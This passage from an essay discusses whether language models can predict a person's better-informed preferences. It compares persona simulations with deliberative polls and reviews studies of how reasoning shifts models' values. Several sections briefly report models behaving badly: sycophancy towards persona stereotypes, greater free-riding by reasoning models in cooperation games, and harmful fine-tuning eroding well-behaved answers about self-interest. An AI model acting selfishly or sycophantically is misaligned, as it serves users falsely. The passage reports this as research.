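Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an advisor is hard to imagine, but doesn't show that one is impossible. He also observes that both arguments depend on the advisor knowing everything about the options. The arguments have much less force against an advisor who knows only what the person is capable of knowing.

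Rosati's example also relies on a person who lacks the relevant feelings altogether. Sobel points out that people happily ask locals where to eat, and that advice based on what they would like if they knew more doesn't feel alien to them. Despite his own criticisms of informed-desire accounts, he regarded them as the most plausible theories of well-being available. Rosati makes a related argument that these accounts identify a person with her current motives and so leave no room for ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motives.

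The amnesia and the madness matter little to someone who only wants a useful estimate, because a model can predict Ana's choice without living her possible lives. Disagreement between her possible selves is a reason to report the uncertainty. But if some of what matters about the depot can be learned only by working there, more reading may not improve the estimate much.

Rosati's worry about the changed self also matters, particularly when the prompt asks for a fully informed Ana. Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that what an informed self could reasonably want a person to want depends on what it could reliably convey to her. Ana can apply something like this limit by asking the model for its reasons as well as its verdict. If she can't follow the reasons, or they don't move her at all, she has little ground for treating the verdict as hers.

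### Choosing between life stories

A language model can at least compare lives from the outside. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked a sample of Americans and GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to choose between pairs of fictional lives.

Each life was a story of several paragraphs, running from birth to death. The researchers wrote one sample to show the format but did not use it in the experiment. In it, Mia Cassopolis tours with her brothers' folk band, spends much of her earnings on cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The experiment used 28 other stories, and the researchers randomly varied their details, including income, age at death (from 60 to 90) and whether the story mentioned hardship at work. In each survey, people saw six pairs of lives and chose which life in each pair they would prefer for themselves.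 People who took a second survey about four weeks later saw one of their earlier pairs again. The main analysis used 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble American adults.

The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs and told it that it was an adult American. In one version it had to answer at once with a single letter, and in another it could reason first. They ran these tests before publishing any of the human results, so the model couldn't have learned those results in training.

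GPT-5.4's choices matched a person's more often than a stranger's did, but less often than the person's own choices from a month earlier. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and about 68% when it reasoned first. People repeated their own earlier choice 74% of the time.

The model had an advantage over a stranger partly because it answered more consistently. The researchers separated this consistency from its grasp of what people prefer. They estimated that people acted on a stable preference about 70% of the time and otherwise chose at random, while the model acted on a stable preference 91% of the time when it answered at once. In an average pair, about 80% of people really preferred one life and 20% the other, a margin of 0.59 before rounding. A model that always identified the majority's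 favourite would therefore have a correlation of 0.70 × 0.91 × 0.59, or 0.38, with individual choices. The observed correlation was 0.33, about 86% of that. On this calculation, GPT-5.4 inferred the majority's preference in that share of pairs and guessed in the rest. With reasoning, the share was 92%. Both percentages have a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so they are compatible with 100%.

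The researchers also calculated how much income people would give up for other things in a life. When the model answered without reasoning, it valued each story's fixed contents, such as family, career and hobbies, about as much as people did. It valued a longer life 44% more than people did, though that gap could be due to chance. With reasoning, the gap grew to 126%, even though reasoning had improved the model's predictions of people's choices. The order of the stories also affected its answers. Without reasoning, it favoured the second story about five times as strongly as people favoured the first, so it makes sense to run such a prompt with the stories in both orders.

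These results are impressive, but they don't answer Sobel. The people in the study had not lived either life, and typically spent about two minutes on each pair. GPT-5.4 reproduced how Americans judge lives from a short description, perhaps including their mistakes. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether the model captures people's preferences or copies their biases. A test of the knowledge Sobel has in mind would compare the model's predictions with what people thought after trying both options, such as drivers who had moved to the depot.

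The study also gives Ana reason to doubt that describing herself in more detail will bring the model's answer closer to her own. The researchers gave the model each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added the person's answers to eight questions about topics such as risk, hardship, money and long life. The model's choices changed considerably and became less consistent. With all these details, the correlation between its choices and people's rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when it answered immediately, but fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it reasoned first.

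## Simulated informed opinion compared with real informed opinion

Ana hasn't done her month of study on road charges, but researchers have questioned other people before and after they studied an issue. The political scientist James Fishkin developed a method for this in the 1980s called the deliberative poll. The organisers survey a representative sample of the public and then bring them together, usually for a long weekend. The participants read balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree. At the end they privately fill in the same questionnaire.

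Revel and Pénigaud (*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, 2025) call the argument for deliberative polls fundamentally counterfactual, because the polls show what the public would want if it were better informed, which may not be what it wants now. An idealizing prompt is meant to elicit the same kind of opinion from a model, but a deliberative poll collects it from real people who now know more, have thought for longer and have talked with others. The poll therefore meets several of Yudkowsky's conditions at once, on a small scale, and is the nearest thing to a record of what people think once informed. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses such polls as a standard for judging whether chatbots influence their users legitimately.

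### America in One Room

One of the best-documented deliberative polls is America in One Room, which brought 526 registered American voters to Dallas for four days in September 2019. Participants received a briefing with the strongest arguments for and against 47 policy proposals, then discussed the proposals in groups of about 13. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports how their opinions changed. A control group of 844 answered the same questions twice without the briefing or discussion, and their opinions hardly changed.

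The participants' views changed a great deal on some questions. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Democratic support for "baby bonds", which would give every child a government-funded nest egg, fell from 62% to 21%. The two parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most sharply. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' warmth towards Republicans also rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' warmth towards Democrats from 20 to 35.

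The participants' average score on seven factual questions rose from 46% before the weekend to 60% after it, according to the organisers' summary, *America in One Room*. They were still far from fully informed. Althaus's method sets everyone's knowledge score to 1, so it simulates a fully informed public, which no deliberative poll has produced.

According to Participedia, an online collection of cases of public participation, 2,741 people eligible for the event completed the first questionnaire, and the organisers assembled the 526 participants from those who agreed to take part. People willing to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers may learn differently from others.

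It is also unclear which of a person's later opinions counts as the informed one. Fishkin and colleagues found in follow-up surveys that some effects faded, while others, such as differences in voting intention, lasted more than a year. The organisers of a later poll, Stanford University's *America in One Room Climate and Energy*, were asked whether people return to their old opinions when they go home, and replied that they do "to some degree". In the months after a poll, participants may forget some of the arguments, or they may find flaws in them.

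Discussion may distort opinions as well as inform them. People may drift towards the group's average, push each other to extremes, or defer to the group's more privileged members. *Deliberative Distortions?* looked for these effects in 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls, and found that none was routine or strong. That is reassuring about the discussions, but Revel and Pénigaud point out that participants still have to choose among options somebody else wrote.

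Deliberative polls are hard to compare with a language model mainly because participants do more than read a briefing. They also talk, meet people who disagree with them and expect to give reasons. A model given the briefing receives only the information. Researchers used a randomized poll around New Haven, Connecticut, to try to find out which parts of the process change opinions. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials, describes it as the first rigorous evaluation of its kind. Fishkin and colleagues conclude, from polls that separated the parts, that people who receive only information change their opinions little or not at all.

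### Five models and the same briefing

*Before You Poll with LLMs* used America in One Room to test language models. The researchers made a persona for each of the 526 participants from 13 facts, including party, age, race, income, state and marital status. They asked each persona survey questions with answers from 0 to 10, then asked again with a balanced briefing before each question. The model never saw its earlier answer, just as the participants didn't see theirs. GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions as all 526 personas. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20 questions as all 526, and the other three models answered 20 as 100 of them.

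The researchers sorted the results into four classes. A *match* is a change in the same direction as people's and of similar size. An *overshoot* goes in the right direction but much too far, a *reversal* goes the other way, and *rigidity* means almost no change despite the briefing.

No model matched people on the questions about hostility to the other party. These questions measured agreement with five statements about "those people" (the other party's supporters), such as the claim that they are not thinking clearly. The table gives the average change in agreement, which the researchers treat as a change in hostility.

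| | Average change | Class |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.21 | |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | Reversal |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | Overshoot |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | Overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | Overshoot |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | Rigidity |

GPT-5.1 became more hostile whether it answered as Democrats, Republicans or independents. Its answers moved in the opposite direction from people's on four of the five hostility statements, but on only 12 of the 47 policy questions. DeepSeek's answers barely changed. About 97% of its answers to the hostility statements changed by less than one point, compared with about 25% of people's.

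The sizes of the overshoots are not very reliable, because one of the five statements is friendly. It says the other side has good reasons, and people agreed with it a full point more after deliberating, which the average counts as an increase in hostility. With that statement reversed so that all five point the same way, people's change becomes −0.62, GPT-5.1's +0.53 and Gemini's −1.31. GPT-5.1 still moves in the wrong direction, but Gemini moves about twice as far as people rather than six and a half times as far. The size of people's change also depends on the questions asked. Participants' warmth towards the other party rose by 13 or 14 points out of 100, which would be 1.3 or 1.4 on a ten-point scale.

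A model can also change in the wrong direction and still end up with better answers. Before the briefing, GPT-5.1's average scores on the five statements were typically 1.57 points away from people's. Afterwards they were 1.15 points away. Gemini moved in the right direction on average, but its gap grew from 0.74 to 1.43 points. The briefing therefore improved GPT-5.1 if Ana wanted an informed person's answer, but the model's change pointed the wrong way if she wanted to know how learning would change her.

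Individual answers also changed much more than the averages suggest. A typical participant's answer to a hostility statement moved about two points, up or down, but these changes nearly cancelled out, leaving an average change of −0.21. Some of this movement must be noise, because people don't use a ten-point scale exactly the same way twice, but some may come from people learning different things from the same weekend. Even a model that predicted the average change perfectly might not be able to predict whether Ana's answer would go up or down.

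### Pasta, party names and self-sycophancy

To test whether the briefing's content caused the changes, the researchers replaced it with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as the history of pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1 and Gemini then both changed by −0.75. GPT-5.1's reversal disappeared, so it had depended on the political content.

But the articles on pasta, which should not have changed anything, made the personas less hostile by more than three times the −0.21 recorded for people after a weekend of deliberation. This suggests that putting any long text before the question alters the answer. Compared with the irrelevant articles, the political briefing made GPT-5.1 more hostile by 1.25 points and Gemini less hostile by 0.61. Similarly, if four pages on traffic turn Ana's simulated opposition into support, she should check whether four pages on chess do too.

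In another test, the researchers replaced "those people" with the name of a party and excluded independents. GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile to the other party (+0.24) and much less critical of their own (−1.09). Gemini's became less hostile to the other party (−0.34) and more critical of their own (+0.42). The persona and briefing stayed the same, so only the party named in the question can account for the difference between a model's two results.

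The researchers call the behaviour *self-sycophancy*. In ordinary sycophancy, a language model tends to tell users what they want to hear. In self-sycophancy, it conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the information it has received. On this account, GPT-5.1 has learned that partisans dislike the other party, and a political briefing prompts it to act out that dislike. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence, which comes entirely from the models' answers, can't distinguish a separate process of retrieving a stereotype from ordinary associations learned in training.

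The account fits GPT-5.1 well, but I find it less convincing for Gemini.

 

The researchers say that Gemini stereotypes partisans as favouring their own side. Yet four of the five statements are critical, so a change of +0.42 should mean that its personas became more critical of their own party. Much of Gemini's original overshoot may also have come from the vague phrase "those people". Its Democratic and Republican personas changed by about −1.5 when the question used that phrase, but by only −0.34 when it named the party.

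The researchers also tried four remedies. These results are rough because each hostility question accounts for 20 percentage points of the reversal rate.

- Showing personas the responses of other participants cut GPT-5.1's reversals from four questions to one. But it made Gemini's overshoot much worse, from 6.5 to 18 times the human change.
- Having Gemini reason before answering removed its two reversals, but it still moved 5.7 times as far as people.
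- Putting the persona's description before the briefing had almost the same effect on Gemini as reasoning did.
- Leaving out the persona's party removed one of Gemini's two reversals and reduced its overshoot to 4.3 times.

These multiples all use the average that leaves the friendly statement unreversed, so they probably exaggerate the overshoots. The more useful finding is that one remedy helped one model and harmed another, so someone writing an idealizing prompt can't assume that a technique that worked with one model will work with the next.

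All these comparisons also use a human figure that reflects the effect of the whole weekend. Participants had spent four days with supporters of the other party, which could plausibly explain why they disliked them less. Nobody knows how the same people would have changed if they had only read the briefing at home. If Fishkin and colleagues are right that information alone changes little, DeepSeek's rigidity might be the most realistic result in the table. Even GPT-5.1's reversal would look more human if information alone can "backfire" and entrench partisans, as they warn, but the evidence for this is weak. Wood and Porter (2019) found essentially none in a study of 52 issues and 10,100 people.

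### The Shin-Kori reactors

Jang and colleagues' simulated discussions had nearly the same outcome whether or not the personas could see each other's contributions. They also compared their personas with a real deliberative poll. In 2017, a citizens' panel in South Korea considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a final three-day session. Among panel members who chose a side, 57.0% favoured resuming construction at the start, 59.3% after the study materials and 59.2% at the end.

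Jang and colleagues built 498 personas from the records of respondents to the first survey, from which the organisers had drawn the panel. They chose records to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. But the prompt included only each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The personas first gave their opinion, then read a short summary of each side's case and answered again. They then held discussions in the same format as in the earlier experiments.

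The table shows what percentage of the personas that chose a side were for resuming construction. The last two columns give the final results of two variations.

| | Start | After summaries | After discussion | After monologue | Real first answer restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
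| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

The models' initial support for resuming construction ranged from 29% to 89%, and after the discussion all six had a majority for halting it. The summaries moved five of them towards halting, while the study materials moved the real panel slightly towards resuming. Qwen is another example of a plausible answer produced by the wrong change. Its support after the summaries was 61.4%, close to the panel's 59.3%, but it had fallen from 89%.

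The models' personas did reproduce some of the differences in opinion between groups. Where two groups of real respondents, divided by age or party for instance, differed by more than five points, the personas put the groups in the right order in at least 17 of 21 comparisons. But they were wrong about how much support each group gave and how information and discussion would change it.

The panel's steady percentages also don't show how far the undecided share fell, from 35.8% at the start to 3.3% by the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming construction therefore rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting it from about 28% to 39%. Deliberation helped people make up their minds, and the undecided split in roughly the same proportions as everyone else. When Jang and colleagues gave the personas a third option of reserving judgement, between 11% and 67% took it at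 the start, depending on the model. After the discussion, two models had no undecided personas left, while 27% of Claude-Haiku-5.5's personas were still undecided.

When Jang and colleagues repeated the monologue control with these personas, the final shares differed by at most nine points from those after real exchanges.

### Whose words the model follows

For the last column of the table, Jang and colleagues added a line to each persona's first speaking turn with the real respondent's answer from the first survey, unless that respondent had been undecided. This brought every model closer to the panel's final result, mostly because the personas adopted the answer in the line. For 30% to 49% of the personas that received the line, it contradicted the answer they had given after reading the summaries. Between 88% and 100% of those personas ended on the side of the added answer.

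The effect seems to depend on the persona's own words. In a related experiment on three other policy questions, GPT-6-sol's personas opened by arguing for a side the researchers had assigned, and none of them later abandoned it. That was still true when the researchers hid a like-minded persona's speeches before asking for opinions, but 47% abandoned their assigned side when the researchers hid the persona's own speeches instead.

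In the source-label test, which measured this more directly, Jang and colleagues gave each persona an argument against its position on the reactors and varied only the argument's stated source. With no source, 74.5% of GPT-6-sol's personas changed sides. That fell to 33.5% when the argument was attributed to an expert and 18.1% when it was attributed to another participant, but rose to 92.6% when it was labelled as the persona's own previous turn. In all six models, between 81% and 93% of personas changed sides when the argument was labelled as their own, and fewer did when it was attributed to another participant than when it had no source.

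The panel never took this test, so we don't know how far people would behave the same way. People have reasons to trust an expert more than a stranger, and to stand by what they have just said. But someone who has argued for resuming construction and then reads a speech for halting it, labelled as their own, would probably notice that the speech wasn't theirs.

If Ana asks the model to argue as her informed self and then to give that self's conclusion, the arguments it has just made may determine the conclusion. She would do better to ask for the conclusion in a separate conversation, or to ask for the arguments on both sides first. Whether to mention her present view is a harder choice. If she says that she opposes the charge, the model may stick to that view whatever the evidence shows, but without that information it may reach a position that has little to do with her.

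Real people's first answers were good evidence of their final ones, at least on average. A forecast that the panel's split would not change would have missed the final result by 2.2 points, while the models missed it by 10 to 29 points after discussion without the restated line. On the hostility statements in America in One Room, no model did better than a forecast that nobody would change, either. Such a forecast would fail badly on other questions, including baby bonds. Still, it is a sensible minimum for an idealizing prompt to beat, and it needs no new information, because Ana already knows what she thinks now.

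### The plant with another name

All six models had information about the real panel's recommendation to finish the reactors. This might have distorted the simulation, so Jang and colleagues reran it with a fictional plant called Garam, removing the date and local place names but keeping the arguments. No model came more than two points closer to the panel's final result, and three moved further away. GPT-6-luna's final support for resuming construction fell from 45.0% to 18.7%.

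Memory of the outcome therefore doesn't explain why the models failed. If anything, the real names may have helped some of them, since those models showed less support for resuming once the names were removed. So when a model appears to predict informed opinion correctly on a famous issue, its ability still has to be tested on a case it can't recognise.

The control does not show why all six models ended on the side of halting construction. They may share a default position on nuclear power, or the summary against the reactors, which described accident risks and waste that lasts for hundreds of thousands of years, may have influenced their answers more. Asking the models the same question without any persona, before and after the summaries, would help distinguish these explanations.

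### How far the results carry over to idealizing prompts

Both experiments described an ordinary person to the model, supplied some information and asked for an opinion. Neither told the model to answer as a wiser version of that person, an instruction that might produce larger, smaller or different changes. But the experiments gave the models more help than Ana's original prompt does, because they supplied the evidence that her prompt only says she has studied. If a model misjudges how people respond to information it has been given, telling it that a person has studied the information gives it no obvious way to do better.

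A model that disagrees with participants in a deliberative poll might still be closer to their ideal selves, since real participants may keep opinions that they would give up after a year of thought. But the models' results can't all be right. More information made simulated ideal partisans more hostile to the other party in GPT-5.1 and much less hostile in Gemini, and both can't be true of the same people. When a model's answer differs from those of the only people who have actually been through the process, the claim that the model is right needs support beyond the answer itself.

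A more serious limitation is that five or even 13 facts in a persona may be too few to show what a person would make of an argument. Two people of the same age, job and party may disagree about nuclear power because one of them lives near a reactor or has a sister who builds them. Longer descriptions don't always help. On eight other Korean policy questions, Jang and colleagues found that GPT-6-sol's answers differed from national surveys by an average of 41 percentage points with no persona, 30 with four demographic facts and 31 with a full written biography. Those biographies were synthetic, though, so their details couldn't reveal a real person's reasons.

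Simulations built from a person's own answers are more promising. Those in *Twin-2K-500* used hundreds of answers per person and predicted people's present opinions fairly well. The paper didn't test how those opinions change with learning, and no one seems to have published a replication of either deliberative-poll comparison using this kind of personal data.

The models have also changed. The researchers ran the America in One Room test in December 2025 and January 2026, on models that are now old. The Shin-Kori experiments, from August to October 2026, used mostly newer models, and the errors were still large. But both teams turned reasoning off where they could. The only exception among the simulated participants was the remedy in which Gemini reasoned first, which corrected its direction. Most of the first study's answers were also bare numbers, which left no room to work through the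 briefing. We can therefore learn little from these results about how a current model would do with a person's full history and time to reason.

In a better test, participants would describe their opinions, their reasons and what might change their minds before a real deliberative poll. A model would use these descriptions to predict each person's final answers, once with the briefing and once with the briefing plus an instruction to answer as the person's better-informed self. Some participants would read the briefing at home without joining the discussion, to give the model a fair human comparison. The researchers could then see whether the instruction made the predictions more accurate, and whether either set was more accurate than assuming that no one's opinions would change.

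## Thinking longer and being more consistent

The traffic studies would give Ana new facts, whereas thinking longer and being more consistent would affect how she gets from what she already knows to an opinion. *Thinking longer* means having more time to work out the consequences of her beliefs, imagine cases and notice objections. *Being more consistent* means that her judgments could all be true together and that her preferences don't run in a circle, as they would if she preferred driving to depot work, depot work to retraining, and retraining to driving. Consistency removes what Yudkowsky calls muddle.

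People often find contradictions in their opinions by thinking about them, so thinking longer and being more consistent tend to go together. But Ana could think about road charges for a year and still hold conflicting opinions, or become consistent in a minute by dropping whichever opinion was awkward.

### Saying that someone has reflected

Ana can tell a model that her imagined self "has thought about this for years", but the model can still answer with its next word, without anyone having done that thinking.

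She can instead let the model reason before it answers. If it first writes several paragraphs about the charge, its answer can depend on intermediate conclusions that weren't in the prompt. Researchers call this reasoning a *chain of thought*. Developers now train models to produce it at length, and often let users turn it on or off or limit its length in *tokens*, the pieces of text a model reads and writes.

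Ana could tell the effects apart by running her prompt with and without the sentence about years of thought, each with reasoning on and off. If adding the sentence changes the answer from "oppose" to "support" even with reasoning off, deliberation can't explain the change.

### What reasoning changes in a model's answers

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that written-out reasoning shifts the values models express. They gave models 242 questions from the World Values Survey and converted the answers into scores for the ten basic values in Schwartz's theory. The theory arranges these values in a circle, with self-enhancement (power and achievement) opposite self-transcendence (concern for other people and nature), and conservation (security, conformity and tradition) opposite openness to change.

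With reasoning, the average score rose by 0.056 for hedonism and 0.047 for achievement, the two largest rises, and fell by 0.014 for power. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning moves models towards self-enhancement and conservation. The self-enhancement part of that conclusion is only loosely supported, because power is central to self-enhancement and its score fell, while hedonism borders on openness to change. The shifts are also small compared with the effect of a prompt designed to raise one model's score for power, which took it from 0.44 to 0.85, about seven times the rise in hedonism. The four models whose shifts the paper illustrates, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2, are also old. The study is good evidence that reasoning changes the values a model expresses, but weak evidence about the direction of that change in a current model.

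Turning on reasoning seldom changed models' verdicts on moral dilemmas in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), which tested five models on 100 scenarios, three times with reasoning on and three times with it off or at its minimum. The majority verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. The models also named the ethical theory behind each verdict, and that label changed in 9 to 19% of scenarios. So reasoning more often led a model to justify the same verdict differently than to change its verdict.

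Some of these changes are noise, because repeating a question in the same mode changed the verdict in up to seven scenarios. The reasoning was also often very short. Claude averaged 33 tokens, perhaps two sentences, while Qwen averaged 2,639. Madur's results are therefore weak evidence of what a model would conclude after long deliberation.

Madur also found that reasoning increased agreement among the models on the 21 scenarios that had divided them. On average, 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed without reasoning, and 6.7 agreed with it. Madur calls this suggestive, since it wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. The result also calls for caution because Madur selected these scenarios for the models' disagreement the first time, so any noisy second run would tend to show more agreement.

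A difference that seems to come from reasoning can also come from the wording of a question. An earlier study had suggested that reasoning models are more utilitarian, meaning readier to sacrifice one person to save several. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) tested this with four models and several wordings. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. When the prompt named the problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, endorsed pulling it only 14% of the time and often refused or gave no clear answer. When the prompt described the situation, GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever every time, and the reasoning models did so at least 94% of the time.

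The reasoning and non-reasoning models still differed on the footbridge case, where saving the five requires pushing someone off a bridge. When the prompt described the case, the reasoning models o3-mini and o3 endorsed pushing 71% and 43% of the time, and the two models without reasoning never did. But GPT-4o-mini, one of the two without reasoning, endorsed it 92% of the time when asked whether pushing was "morally permissible". These models differ in more than reasoning, so Madur's comparison within each model isolates the effect of reasoning better.

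The form of the answer may matter more than reasoning. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 35.2% of verdicts changed across three ways of asking for the same judgment, one of which put the explanation before the verdict. If Ana compares prompts with and without reasoning, she should keep everything else the same.

### Selfish in games, well behaved in questionnaires

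Reasoning has had much larger effects in economic games. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had GPT-4o play a game in which each of four players either keeps some points or gives them to a common pool. The game doubles the pool and divides it equally among the players. If each player has 100 points and all four give, each ends with 200. If one keeps their points while the others give, that player ends with 250. Whatever the others do, a player ends with 50 more points by keeping, but if everyone keeps, everyone ends with only 100.

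GPT-4o gave its points in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first worked through 15 steps. Other model families also cooperated less with reasoning, though by very different amounts. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave in all 100 trials and its reasoning version in only 2, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave in 99 without reasoning and 93 with it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also found more free-riding among reasoning models in a version of the game where players could choose to join an institution that punished free-riders.

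Li and Shirado compare this with a finding that people who decide faster cooperate more, which they note is still in dispute. If it is right, a more reflective Ana might be less generous, and a model that became less generous would be simulating her correctly. But GPT-4o produced its own list of steps, and in one example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". A person thinking for longer might instead consider what happens if everyone keeps their points.

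Other tests show the opposite pattern. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one model gave the well-behaved answer to questions about self-interest 84% of the time without reasoning and 97% of the time when it could reason for up to 4,096 tokens. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), which examines whether models recommend deception as the consequences of honesty get worse, concludes that reasoning leads to honesty.

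Reasoning may move a model towards whatever it has learned to treat as a good answer to that kind of question, which would explain all of these results. In a game with points, that is the choice with the highest payoff, and in a question about an AI's conduct, it is the choice its developers rewarded. Nobody has shown that this is the cause, but if it is, the way Ana frames her question would affect the answer the model reaches by thinking longer. The model might calculate wages if she asks "What would I decide about the job?" but not if she asks "What kind of life would I choose?"

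### Whose thinking is it?

Turning on reasoning makes the model think longer, but Ana asked about her own thinking. She would do that between deliveries and in arguments with her children, and she would draw on memories that aren't in the prompt.

That may not matter if the model reasons from Ana's aims. A good solicitor can work out what a client should want from a contract without thinking as the client does. But what Ana would conclude if she thought longer depends on her own habits of thought, some of which she would keep.

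Developers of role-playing systems have met a version of this problem. *Thinking in Character* (2025) observes that reasoning models tend to think in a structured, formal style that doesn't suit many characters. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a checklist for evaluators to check that the character's own prejudices and blind spots are present, so that a flawed character doesn't reason "like an omniscient therapist". This is good advice for a current-self prompt, but an idealizing prompt is supposed to remove some blind spots, and "has thought longer" doesn't specify which.

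Ana's description may also influence the answer less as the reasoning goes on. Zhang and colleagues varied the economic conditions, social norms and hierarchies described in their prompts. With reasoning, models responded to these descriptions 10 to 14% less strongly, though they responded 13% more strongly to descriptions of risk. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, training on mostly harmful examples made a model 21 percentage points less likely to give the well-behaved answer about self-interest. When the model first reasoned for up to 256 tokens, the gap was 5 points. That gap came from training, whereas Ana's description is only text in a prompt, but brief reasoning might also make the answers given for different personas more alike.

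A model can also describe a persona correctly and then ignore it. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of characters in simulated stories, includes Isolde Varne, whose persona puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. At a point where that persona calls for force, the model playing her switches to a more cautious choice, just as it does without the persona.

Written-out reasoning does give Ana something to check. She can ask the model to identify which of her statements each step relies on, and strike out the steps she wouldn't take. She should also check that the conclusion follows from the steps, because *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some models' moral justifications systematically failed to match the actions they chose.

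### Different paths, different conclusions

Even if the reasoning is faithful to Ana, it may not lead to a single conclusion. Reflection is *path dependent* when its conclusion depends on where it starts or on the order in which things come up. Suppose Ana spends a year among trade unionists and a year among economists, and would hear the same arguments whichever group came first. If she started with the unionists, they might teach her to ask who loses from any change, and she might then listen to the economists with that question in mind. If she started with the economists, she might learn to ask what a policy costs overall, and then find the unionists narrow.

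*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites evidence that people's moral judgments depend to some extent on wording and on the order of scenarios. It adds that nobody has settled whether models are more sensitive than people.

Models can change their answers as a conversation grows. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, gave them a task, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet had changed 24.9%. Reading alone had smaller effects. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%.

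These experiments compare a model before and after a task, so they don't isolate the effect of order. Giving a model the same texts in different sequences would test this directly. The experiments still make path dependence likely, because a model that reasons at length adds to the text it reads. An early argument for the charge stays in its context while it generates the next one. Jang and colleagues' personas often changed sides while they could see only their own earlier speeches.

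Philosophers drawn to theories of idealized values have worried that this undermines the idea of a single ideal self. Ana's values, beliefs and habits are mixed together and partly in conflict, so one can't improve the rest of her and leave her values alone. Idealizing her is meant to produce coherent values from this mixture, so nobody can test the procedure by checking that it preserved them. Someone has to say which procedure counts, and there are three obvious places to look for an answer.

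A procedure that could be best for anyone, such as learning all the facts, may still not give Ana a single answer. If facts can't determine whether she should care more about her income or the city's air, learning all of them won't settle the question, and her conclusion might still depend on which she learned first.

The reflection procedure could be the one Ana now favours, but she may not favour one, or she may be wrong about the one she favours. For example, someone who trusts a charismatic preacher might choose to do all their reflecting under the preacher's guidance. It is also unclear why Ana's opinions about how to reflect should overrule her other opinions.

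The right procedure for reflection could instead be the one the person would favour after reflecting, but that is circular unless something else determines how she reflects. Accepting any procedure she would approve of afterwards doesn't help either, because successful brainwashing also leaves people glad that it happened.

Every reasonable way of reflecting may lead to the same conclusion, or at least most may rule out the same things. Very few versions of Ana would want her children to breathe dirtier air for no benefit to anyone. Where these versions disagree, she can treat them as a group of advisers and decide how much to defer to each. No imagined self can make that decision for her, because she would first have to decide to listen to it.

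### Sampling and voting

In Muehlhauser and Williamson's parliament, a person's many idealized selves vote. This gives a better estimate of what is good for Ana than picking one version does. But the result depends on which versions get seats and on a voting rule that somebody has to choose.

Ana can try a small version with three short texts, about air quality, drivers' earnings and fairness, which can go in six orders. For each order, she begins half of the conversations by saying that she opposes the charge and half by saying that she is undecided, which makes 12 paths. She runs each path ten times, in a fresh conversation each time, and asks for her informed self's answer at the end.

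Suppose 66 of the 120 answers support the charge, or 55%. If each path produced five or six votes in favour, the model can't predict what she would think on any path. But if the six paths that began with her opposition produced one vote each and the six that began with indecision produced ten each, the total would also be 66. The answer would then depend almost entirely on the opening line, which the 55% figure would hide. Ana should look at the paths separately before counting votes.

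She should also run all of them on the same day. Himmelreich sent the same prompt to the same version of GPT-4o on two dates nine days apart, and the share of answers in favour of pulling the lever fell from 30% to 14%.

All 120 answers in the parliament come from one model, so if they are unanimous, the reason may be that model's default position. Ten runs without her description, and ten more on a different company's model, would help her judge how much of the agreement is specific to her.

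### Three judgments that can't all be true

Consistency looks like an easier instruction, since there are clear rules for what counts as a contradiction. Suppose Ana believes all of the following:

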